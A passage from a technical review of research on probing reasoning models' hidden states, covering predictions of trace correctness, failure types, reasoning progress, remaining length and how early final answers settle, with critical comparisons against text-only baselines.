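| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Probe after regressing out five variables | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Before evaluating the probe, the researchers decided to credit it with using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best alternative by at least 0.05. Its lead was about 0.036 for both models, which is reliably above zero but below that threshold. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe detects something that the eleven features miss. However, those features leave out most of a trace's content, and a stronger text classifier might close the gap. The choice of classifier matters, because the probe would have met the 0.05 threshold against logistic regression.

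The five variables in the last row are trace length, problem difficulty, the dataset the problem came from, answer length, and whether the answer is a number. The signal that remains after controlling for them is well above chance. But a difficulty rating captures only part of how hard a problem is for a particular model, so some of the remaining signal may still reflect difficulty.

### Three kinds of failed trace

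A wrong final answer does not show where the reasoning failed. To find out, Subhnil and colleagues cut each wrong trace at several points, usually every second step, and had the model continue from each cut 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that end correctly estimates the chance of success from that point, *V*ₜ. A trace can go wrong for a while and then recover, so they also looked at later points in the same trace:

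*V*\*ₜ = the highest value of *V* at step *t* or any later step

They call a trace recoverable at step *t* if *V*\*ₜ is above 0.1. This gives three kinds of failure:

- **Never solvable:** the trace is not recoverable even at the start, before any reasoning. The researchers call this a capability gap.
- **Lost at one step:** the trace is recoverable until a certain step and not from that step on.
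- **Still recoverable:** even at the last point tested, more than 10% of continuations succeed. The researchers call this a near miss.

"Never solvable" is relative to this procedure. Each continuation could use at most 4,096 tokens, and more attempts might have found a right answer.

The next table shows how common each kind was and how often the probe missed it. A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

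| Kind of wrong trace | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solvable | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

High miss rates are unsurprising because most traces are right, so even a well-calibrated probe will score many wrong ones above 0.5. The difference in miss rates between the kinds of wrong trace is more informative. It may arise because a trace that follows a single error to a consistent conclusion resembles a successful trace more than an undecided one does.

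The researchers then adjusted for trace length, answer position, difficulty and the initial chance of success. For the 8B model, the probe still missed traces lost at one step 12.5 percentage points more often than recoverable ones. For the 4B model, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect to count.

A different probe on the same hidden states reversed this ordering. On wrong traces, it learned to predict the share of successful continuations rather than the final outcome. For the 8B model, the original probe gave a higher score to a trace lost at one step than to a recoverable one 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new probe. The new labels make this result more likely, since recoverable traces by definition have more successful continuations at the end. The labels may not be the only cause, because the new probe could also use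 later steps when scoring earlier ones, and its training used different step weights and a different schedule. The original ordering therefore reflects the design of the probe as well as the model.

Distinguishing traces that were never solvable from those lost at one step was harder. A classifier on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.58 for the 4B model and 0.65 for the 8B model, below the best alternatives without hidden states (0.62 and 0.67). Subhnil and colleagues reached 0.67 and 0.72 with a classifier on features from transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward updates using features that are mostly inactive. Its lead over the alternatives without hidden states met the required 0.05 for the 8B model and narrowly missed it for the 4B model.

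### Locating the step where a trace fails

If a probe could find the fatal step, a model could go back to just before it and try again. The median fatal step comes 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so a simple way to guess its location is to pick the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length.

For the 4B model, this length rule came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained directly on fatal steps averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, the only probe tested reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

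A probe that reads a trace only up to the current step also cannot determine whether that step was fatal, because that depends on what happens later. Suppose two traces share the same first ten steps, after which only 5% of continuations succeed. In one, the chance of success stays below 10% from then on, so the trace was already lost at step 10. In the other, the model corrects a sign error at step 14 and the chance rises to 60%, so the trace was not lost. Their hidden states are identical through step 10, so the probe must give both the same score at that point.

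Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe can recover *V*\*ₜ exactly from the first *t* steps only if those steps already determine it. They did not measure how often this happens, and they note that the proof does not explain their results. The probe trained on fatal steps read complete traces, so it was not limited by missing later steps.

They suspect that noisy labels were the main difficulty, since each label depends on only a few continuations. When they labelled 815 traces twice with different numbers of continuations, 84 were given a different failure type the second time. Also, because of an indexing error, the hidden state used for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. A better probe could therefore still succeed.

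### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing a probe's scores for different answers to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation. Bulut made this comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts at each. A probe reading the first four tokens of a trace had an overall AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 that an earlier study reported for a similar probe. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, about chance. It stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

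This result covers only the beginning of a trace, where there may be little to detect. A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 at token 32. The signal was strong in only three problems. In two of them, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, which suggests that the model gave those wrong answers with hardly any reasoning.

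Probes that read complete solutions give more positive results. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, four instruction-tuned models attempted 50 problems five times each. Wrong solutions had average error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right solutions to the same problem, though each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. If the scores follow a bell curve, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, far below the 0.95 that the paper reports across problems. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

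The same paper reports AUROCs of 0.79 for a probe and 0.59 for a text classifier, both applied to the first step of a solution. It concludes that the error does not show in the text. But the classifier used only word frequencies, and other work suggests that a stronger one might have found more in the text.

That evidence comes from Kirin's study of a looped language model. A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one feeds the last layer's output back into the first. Kirin's model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times per token, so each layer gives four hidden states instead of one. Kirin could also train probes to rank finished answers on a standard transformer, so such signals can be read without looping.

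The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. Kirin's probe read hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and he excluded responses that had already stated an answer. On a first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length and the number of steps needed to prove the answer:

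| Information used | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and six facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Hidden states alone did no better than the full baseline. Adding them to that baseline raised AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

The result was clearer when comparing answers to the same question, where difficulty cannot account for the difference. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74%, compared with 52% for the full baseline. In a later analysis of all 237 such pairs, the probe did so in 71%.

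Wording can account for much of the signal, though. Given the same 48 tokens, a word-frequency classifier chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs, and a fine-tuned language model in 72%. The probe's accuracy also depended on which answer came sooner. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model gave the wrong answer after less text than the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of these pairs but only 52% of the others. As in two of Bulut's three problems, the signal may largely reflect a model answering too quickly.

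The result has not clearly held up elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on an earlier version of the same model. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

A modest signal remains after these controls. Probes add a little to the predictions of simple text classifiers, and in some models they can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. There is still little evidence that they detect anything a strong text classifier cannot. The probes of Zhang and colleagues might do better because they read hidden states just after an intermediate answer, but Bulut predicts that comparing answers to the same question would weaken their results substantially.

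A probe that measures only question difficulty could still help decide how many tokens to allow for each question, but it could not decide when to stop within a trace, because the question's difficulty stays the same throughout.

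## Do hidden states show how far along the reasoning is?

Progress through a reasoning trace changes with every token, unlike the question's difficulty, so a signal that tracked it might help decide when to stop. Eisenstadt and colleagues describe their study as the first evidence that language models keep an internal estimate of how far they are through the thinking phase. Their measurement is narrower than this claim because it covers only a token's relative position in the finished trace.

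### Fitting the thinking progress vector

Eisenstadt and colleagues used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Qwen with 32 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 8 billion. They drew 30 problems from MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and 30 from GSM8K, and had each model write five responses to each problem. From the traces that ended properly, they took the last layer's hidden state at every token.

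The thinking progress vector θ, the weight vector of their linear regression, minimises

Σₖ Σⱼ ( θ · **h**ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ − *j*/*N*ₖ )²

where **h**ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the hidden state of token *j* in trace *k*, and the label *j*/*N*ₖ is its relative position among the trace's *N*ₖ tokens. The predicted progress is simply θ · **h**, so it can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Every token counts equally, which gives a 2,000-token trace ten times the weight of a 200-token one.

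The test set was about a fifth of the problems, or roughly six for each model and dataset. A two-layer network did no better on them than the linear regression. Predictions for single tokens are noisy, but averaging each one with the predictions before it, weighting recent tokens most, gave a steadier progress bar.

The researchers then replaced this smoothing with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that processes the hidden states in order and carries a summary forward, and trained it on MATH-500. The GRU had a lower error than the linear regression on both new MATH-500 problems and GSM8K, though its error was slightly higher on GSM8K. But a recurrent network can learn to count tokens, so the lower error does not show that the hidden states contain more information about progress than the linear regression extracts.

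### Drops in predicted progress

The predictions do not always rise steadily. In one combinatorics problem, the 32-billion-parameter model first found the answer with the counting principle. At token 665, it began solving the problem again with the permutations formula, and predicted progress dropped noticeably. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that such drops often coincide with self-checking.

A probe that only counted tokens could not produce these drops. The label *j*/*N* never falls, so each drop moves the estimate in the opposite direction to the label, though it may correct an estimate that was too high. When a model reaches an answer halfway through its trace, the hidden state may resemble those near the end of other traces. The estimate would then be too high and have to fall once the model starts again.

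On average, the prediction also falls at the words "again", "hmm", "wait" and "problem", and rises at "right", "so" and "okay". The hidden state may reflect how much work lies ahead, or the regression may have learned which words tend to come early or late in a trace.

A related experiment leaves the same question open. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov et al., 2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in a response. It examined all 55 occurrences of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's answers to 1,287 GSM8K problems. On average, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions.

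They note that the probe may simply give weight to the word "Wait", which usually appears when many tokens remain. All 55 cases also came from the half of the answers on which the probe was least accurate. In one of them, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained. Comparing uses of "Wait" when many tokens remain with uses when few remain would help distinguish between the two explanations.

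But the current token does not fully explain the estimate. Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe on the model's input vectors, which depend only on the current token, and its error was far higher than that of the probe trained on all layers.

### What the errors should be compared with

A predictor that always outputs 0.5 already has a fairly small mean squared error, because positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

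∫₀¹ (*p* − 0.5)² d*p* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Counting tokens gives a much better estimate of progress than a constant does. Suppose half of all traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000, and we estimate progress by dividing the token count so far by 1,500, with a maximum of 1. The mean squared error is 0.037 on the short traces and 0.021 on the long ones. That is about a third of the constant's error, and the method doesn't use hidden states or text.

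Eisenstadt and colleagues present their prediction errors as bars in charts and describe them as low. They compare the linear regression with the two-layer network and the GRU, but not with a constant prediction, a token count or a classifier that uses only the words. So even an error well below 0.083 would not show that the hidden states contain more information than a token's position and the usual length of a trace.

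Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard ran some of the missing comparisons in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They collected traces from three small models on about 25,000 mathematics problems each: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from.

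On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe for each model chose the right part 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They were off by 1.1 to 1.6 parts on average, while always choosing a middle part would be off by 2.5. Middle layers worked best for all three models. Adding hidden states from the end of the question did not consistently help.

The probes did worse on longer traces, which the researchers had kept out of training. For DeepScaleR, every probe missed by 2.8 to 3.0 parts, which is worse than always choosing the middle.

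Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also tested the probes on traces for other mathematics problems. They compared the probes' estimates of progress with a simpler estimate, the token count so far divided by the average trace length for the same problem set. The next table gives the average error in percentage points. Always answering 50% would give an average error of about 25 points.

| Model | Trace length | Best of six probes | Token count and average length |
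|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | up to 16,000 tokens | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | longer | 15.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | longer | 13.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | longer | 32.0 | 31.7 |

The best probe clearly beats the token count in three of the four rows, so hidden states can add information beyond the token count. But the best of the six probes was chosen using the test data, which favours the probes. In the first row, three of the six did worse than the token count. The other rows use only 30 to 40 traces each. Average length is also a poor guide to progress in unusually long traces, because the token-count estimate stays at 100% once a trace passes the average.

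Part of the error is unavoidable because the label depends on text the model has not yet written. To estimate how much, the researchers cut traces for MATH-500 problems at several points and sampled eight continuations from each. A token's relative position varied with the length of the continuation, by 2.7 percentage points on average for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. These figures are well below the errors in the table, so better predictors should be possible.

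A probe might also estimate position from the type of step the model is carrying out. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that relative position alone helps predict the type of reasoning operation, especially extracting facts from the question and giving the final answer. Reliance on step type would also fit the results of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, whose probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a trace. Such a probe would detect the stage of the work, but it would have little information about position within a long middle section of repeated attempts.

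### Predicting the number of tokens left

If *t* tokens have been written and *r* remain, relative position is *t*/(*t* + *r*). Predicting *r* directly removes the count of tokens so far from the label. Expected length still matters, so Merzouk and colleagues compared their probe with two baselines. One always predicts the median number of tokens remaining. The other estimates the total length from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then subtracts one for each token written.

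Their main experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer without a separate thinking phase. They excluded every response that reached a cap of 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average errors in tokens were:

| Dataset | Median | Countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice in many subjects) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
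| OpenThoughts (long reasoning problems) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The comparison with the countdown is more informative because, where the probe has a lower error, the hidden states contain information about the remaining length that the first estimate did not capture. The probe had a lower error than the countdown on GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA here, but not on MMLU-Pro or OpenThoughts. Across the three models and seven datasets, two of which were simple counting tasks, the probe beat the median in all 20 combinations tested and beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them.

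The first estimate comes partly from surface features of the question. On GSM8K, predicting total length from the prompt's length and words gave an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 42.3 when predicting from the hidden state and 58.7 when always guessing the median. These surface features therefore account for half of the hidden state's advantage over the median.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found even less information at the start of a chain of thought, where hidden states mostly predicted its total length poorly. Two tasks were exceptions, but in both the reasoning grows with the length of the input, so a probe can use input length as a shortcut. Prediction was poor in a task about finding cycles in graphs, where the shortcut was unavailable because the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points.

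### Position in the trace and closeness to an answer

A model can solve a problem before it has written half of its reasoning trace. In the ages example from the first section, the forced answer is correct from token 512 of 1,060 onward. A perfect progress probe would output 0.48 at that token, even though the remaining text doesn't change the answer.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SpecExit*, use a different progress label. They insert an end-of-thinking token after successive paragraphs until the model gives the same answer as it did after its full trace, then discard the rest of the trace. If the shortened trace has *M* tokens, token *j* gets the label *j*/*M*. With the cuts used in the ages example, *M* is 512, so token 256 gets 0.50 instead of 0.24.

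This label is closer to what a stopping rule needs, but the forced answer may match the final one early by chance, then change and later change back. In that case, the shortened trace ends before the model commits to its answer. The matching answer may also be wrong.

Yang and colleagues build their predictor into speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The draft model already uses the main model's hidden states. Yang and colleagues add three outputs to it, for progress, remaining length and confidence, and train them along with its next-token predictions.

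On easy problems, predicted progress rises within the first few sentences. On hard ones, it rises early and then fluctuates heavily while the model re-checks its work, much like the drops that Eisenstadt and colleagues describe. Cutting the training traces at the first sufficient point did not make the signal steady. Yang and colleagues mainly measure how many tokens are saved and how much accuracy is kept when the signal helps decide when to stop, so their results do not show how accurate the progress predictions are.

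### Forecasting the benefit of more reasoning

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FORC*, predict how much further reasoning would help. Given a question *x* and a partial trace *z*, they estimate

ψ(*t* | *x*, *z*) = expected reward after *t* more reasoning tokens

For a question with a definite answer, the reward is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 otherwise, so ψ is the probability of a correct answer. If other runs of the ages problem resembled the recorded one, ψ(0) would be low after 256 tokens because an immediate answer would be wrong, while ψ(256) would be high. After 512 tokens, ψ(0) would already be high and further reasoning would add almost nothing.

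The researchers kept Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters frozen. Their predictor combines the next-to-last layer's hidden states from all tokens so far and makes a separate forecast for each of 17 values of *t*, from 0 to 8,192 in steps of 512. Each forecast consists of two positive numbers, α and β, which define a probability distribution over the reward with mean α/(α + β). For example, (α, β) = (6, 2) and (α, β) = (60, 20) both give a mean of 0.75, but the second pair indicates much less uncertainty.

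Zabounidis and colleagues got training labels by cutting long traces at regular intervals and sampling answers at each cut. They used the success rate at a later cut as the label for the forecast made at an earlier one, which avoided generating new continuations for every pair of cuts.

On four sets of mathematics problems, forecasts matched actual success rates more closely as reasoning went on. Some improvement would be expected because later forecasts cover fewer remaining tokens. A predictor given only each problem's difficulty would also match success rates to some extent, but the researchers did not report that comparison. The forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, which can make a model continue reasoning when it has little left to gain.

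Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, predict both whether a reasoning trace will succeed and how much longer it will run. They argue for combining the two because an unpromising trace may be worth finishing if it is nearly done, while a promising one may take too long. Their method fine-tunes the model to make these predictions using spare entries in its output vocabulary, so the results do not show what an unmodified model's hidden states contain.

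To check the predictions made at the start of a trace, they ran Qwen3-1.7B 256 times on each of a set of competition problems. The predicted and observed distributions over combinations of success and length differed by a total variation distance of 0.46, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Sampling noise accounts for some of this difference, but the predictions were still rough.

*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) also defines remaining progress by future gains in reward rather than by position. It studies models that reason through a series of internal vectors without writing text, so a probe cannot pick up on words such as "wait".

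### Progress signals outside mathematics

The thinking progress vector has been tested only on mathematics. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used a different method, fine-tuning models on mathematical traces to write their own progress estimates, from 0% to 100%, as they reasoned. They also tested these models on five kinds of logic and spatial puzzle. The best model's estimates were off by 15.7 percentage points on the puzzles and 16.1 on mathematics, but simple estimates from token count and average length often did better on the puzzles. The model also solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles, so it was rarely progressing toward a right answer.

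Outside mathematics, there is more evidence for predicting remaining length than for predicting progress. On TriviaQA, the probes of Merzouk and colleagues beat the countdown for both models they tested. Probes did worse when transferred between subjects. A Llama probe trained on GSM8K had an error of 164 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for the median baseline and 122 for a probe trained on MMLU-Pro. Yang and colleagues used their signals on coding, science and logic problems but did not measure progress prediction separately on them. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) extends length prediction to reasoning models that also take images, based on the hypothesis that the question alone largely determines the length.

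The clearest evidence that a model uses a progress signal comes from a much simpler task. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a vision-language model looks at numbered panels and lists the letters from those that show a heart. The researchers took the model's hidden state from one run, after it had listed the letters from panels 2 and 4, and copied it into the start of another run, where the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6.

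If the copied state meant "two answers done", the model should skip two hearts and continue with panel 3. If it meant "panels 2 and 4 done", the next answer should be panel 1. If it meant "done up to panel 4", the next answer should be panel 6. Copying the state at layer 20 produced panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Copying it at layers 13 to 18 mostly produced panel 3, as if the state held only a count.

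Changing the state changed the next answer in the predicted way, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. However, the panels have a fixed order and the model can see all of them from the start, whereas the number of remaining steps in a reasoning trace depends partly on mistakes and checks that have not happened yet.

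## How early is the model's final answer settled?

Boppana and colleagues tested when a model's hidden states reveal its final answer, right or wrong, and whether its written reasoning reveals it at the same point. Their main models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a test covering 57 subjects, and most of its questions require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually need several steps of reasoning.

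### Three ways to predict the final answer

Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final answer letter from partial traces in three ways. The first was an attention-pooling probe that read the hidden states of all tokens so far. They trained it on MMLU traces cut at random points and applied it to GPQA without retraining. The second was forced answering, in which they supplied the opening of the answer so that the model only had to write the letter. The third was a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and named the letter the model seemed likely to choose, or made no prediction if the text didn't clearly favor one.

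On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final letter with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the R1 probe predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time on MMLU and 68% on GPQA.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as though it were undecided even though a probe can already read its final answer with high confidence, and genuine when the text and the internal prediction develop together. In one MMLU trace, R1 answered a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted option B with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and its prediction did not change as the trace went through all four options three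 times.

To compare datasets, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the slopes at every 5% of the trace, and averaged:

*performativity* = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

They also computed it with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and dataset | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
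| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve is its final value minus its initial value, divided by the distance covered. If position runs from 0 to 1 and the monitor improves faster than the probe throughout, 0.417 means the probe's lead shrank by about 42 percentage points.

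The measure therefore captures how much the probe's lead over the monitor shrinks, not how large it is. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would score zero. R1's value of 0.012 on GPQA means that the two accuracies rose at nearly the same rate, though the probe stayed somewhat ahead. Some information about the answer was available early on GPQA too. At the start of R1's traces, at least one of the probe and forced answering was right on about 60% of questions, whereas two uninformed guesses among four options would include the right answer at most half the time. The contrast between the datasets is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1.

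### Why linear probes on single tokens fail here

Linear probes can predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, but a probe that Boppana and colleagues trained on single tokens did little better than chance at predicting R1's final answer. One difference is that a correctness probe is applied just after the model has written an answer, while the probe for the final letter was applied at every token, including tokens in the middle of a sentence about another option.

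The labels differ as well. "Right" can mean much the same thing across questions, but the letter B stands for different content each time. Linear probes may have an easier task when there are two fixed answers and one fixed position. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) averages the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracts one average from the other:

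**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

The probe then scores a new question by how closely the model's hidden state for that question points in the direction of **w**. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) used a linear probe to predict a model's decisions about calling tools, such as a search engine. In some cases, the probe predicted the decision before the model produced any reasoning tokens.

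The training settings may also have lowered the linear probe's accuracy. Boppana and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for the attention-pooling probe and reused them for the linear one. The attention-pooling probe's accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88.0% across the settings they tried, so a linear probe tuned separately might do better.

### Larger models and earlier answers

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller Qwen models distilled from R1. Average probe accuracy rose with size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that larger models need less reasoning because they can recall more of the answers directly.

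In the first half of the trace, the probe's lead over the monitor was smaller for the small models, which would suggest that their written reasoning was less performative. But the gap closed fastest on the full R1. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because R1 and its distilled versions start from different base models. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, probes failed at many layers, possibly because their training was unstable.

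### Backtracking and the probe's confidence

If a model's answer is already fixed when it writes "wait" and reconsiders, the apparent change of mind could be an imitation of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues checked this on R1's MMLU traces. They had the monitor mark every paragraph in which the model backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. They then separated out the 215 of 522 traces (41%) in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout.

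The high-confidence traces had 0.020 such turns per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 in its 124 high-confidence traces (out of 514) and 0.096 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these turns usually reflect real uncertainty. The turns were still about half as common in high-confidence traces as in the others, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Question difficulty could also explain part of the difference, since hard questions would lower the probe's confidence and give the model more to reconsider.

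The evidence doesn't establish whether the model's internal state or its written reasoning changes first. The researchers looked for turns in the written reasoning within ten paragraphs of a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, turns seemed to come before shifts in some comparisons. Changing the window or the size of the shift also changed the results substantially.

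In one trace, the probe's prediction and the answer in the text changed at about the same time. R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At paragraph 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. R1 had therefore not settled on its answer when the probe reached 90% confidence.

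### When the forced answer stops changing

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with short numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. Averaged over these tasks, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on 32% of queries. When it changed, the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

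Noise can easily distort when the last change in the forced answer occurs. Suppose a model has settled on an answer halfway through a 100-sentence trace, but each of the 50 later forced answers has an independent 2% chance of being different. The probability of at least one stray answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and a single one makes the model appear to commit later than it did.

Datta and colleagues therefore smooth the sequence. They accept a new answer only after it has appeared *k* times in a row:

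*Ã*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ if the last *k* forced answers all equal *A*ᵢ; otherwise *Ã*ᵢ = *Ã*ᵢ₋₁

With *k* = 3, the sequence C C C B C C C D D D D becomes C C C C C C C C C D D. The single B disappears, and the lasting change to D appears two sentences late. This rule uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is still reasoning. But if the model first reaches its final answer in the last two sentences, the smoothed sequence never shows the change, and the answer looks settled earlier than it was.

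The results for Qwen3-4B vary widely by task:

| Task | Answer never changes, raw | Answer never changes, smoothed | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 867 (43% of trace) |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 1,193 (52%) |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 98.8% | 856 (57%) |

The 32% average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The answer changes on about three quarters of the numeric problems, but these made up only 500 of the 3,500 queries, while tool selection made up 1,000. The token counts seem to cover only queries whose answer changed, since otherwise nearly all tool-selection tokens would count as coming after the last change. If so, the tool-selection figure of 856 tokens comes from about a dozen traces, yet it counts as much as each other task's figure in the 760-token average.

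Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, also forced an answer after every sentence. They measured the share of sentences needed before the answer stops changing, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences scores 0.7. They report that on mathematics, models typically settle on an answer after about 60% of the steps.

Their results also depend strongly on the task. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the most common values were near 0 on NaturalQuestions (factual questions), about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024. A peak at 0.8 is compatible with a typical figure of 60% because traces that settle very early lower the average. Larger models generally settled earlier, as Boppana and colleagues also found with probes.

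### Why the estimates differ

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, use another method. Instead of forcing an answer, they let the model continue freely from a partial trace eight times and count how many continuations end correctly. For Qwen3 models in thinking mode, they treat the answer as settled once at least six of the eight are right. Their estimate is much earlier than the others:

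| Study | Model and problems | What counts as settled | Typical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, numeric problems where the answer changes | smoothed forced answer stops changing | 48% of tokens |
| Liu and Wang | R1-distilled models, mathematics | forced answer stops changing | 60% of sentences |
| Wang and Zhu | Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | at least 6 of 8 free continuations are right | 25% of tokens |

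The first two rows differ partly because the studies use different models and count different units. Sentences vary in length, so 60% of the sentences may not contain 60% of the tokens. Unlike Liu and Wang, Datta and colleagues also smooth their answers, and the two papers average over different sets of questions.

The answer format also affects how early an answer appears to settle. With four options, a forced guess matches the model's later choice a quarter of the time by chance, but a free answer such as an algebraic expression almost never does. Liu and Wang's GPQA example ends in the expression *r*⁴ rather than an option letter, which may help explain why answers settle so late in their GPQA results. Datta and colleagues found that about 60% of tokens on GPQA came after the last change in the model's answer when they smoothed the answers, and 46% when they did not.

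A settled answer can be wrong. Datta and colleagues measured an accuracy of 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Yet the smoothed answer never changed on 49% of the questions, and on the others 67% of tokens came after the last change. Wang and Zhu's criterion would exclude the wrong answers, because it counts only correct answers as settled.

### What forced answering measures

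Forced answering can miss an answer that the model is about to work out. Wang and Zhu cut Qwen3-32B's traces after 10% of their length. Forced answers were right on 34% of MATH-500 problems, while about 70% of the problems met the criterion of six right continuations. One problem was to find the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), where *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ. All eight continuations reached the right answer, 256, but the forced answer was 4, the intermediate value *f*(*f*(1)). On another problem, the forced answer was 50 instead of −50.

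The gap persisted with five forcing phrases, though it ranged from 39 to 94 percentage points. It shrank as the trace went on, from 54 points at the 10% cut to less than 5 at the 70% cut. A forced answer therefore predicts the answer the model would reach by continuing better late in the trace than early on.

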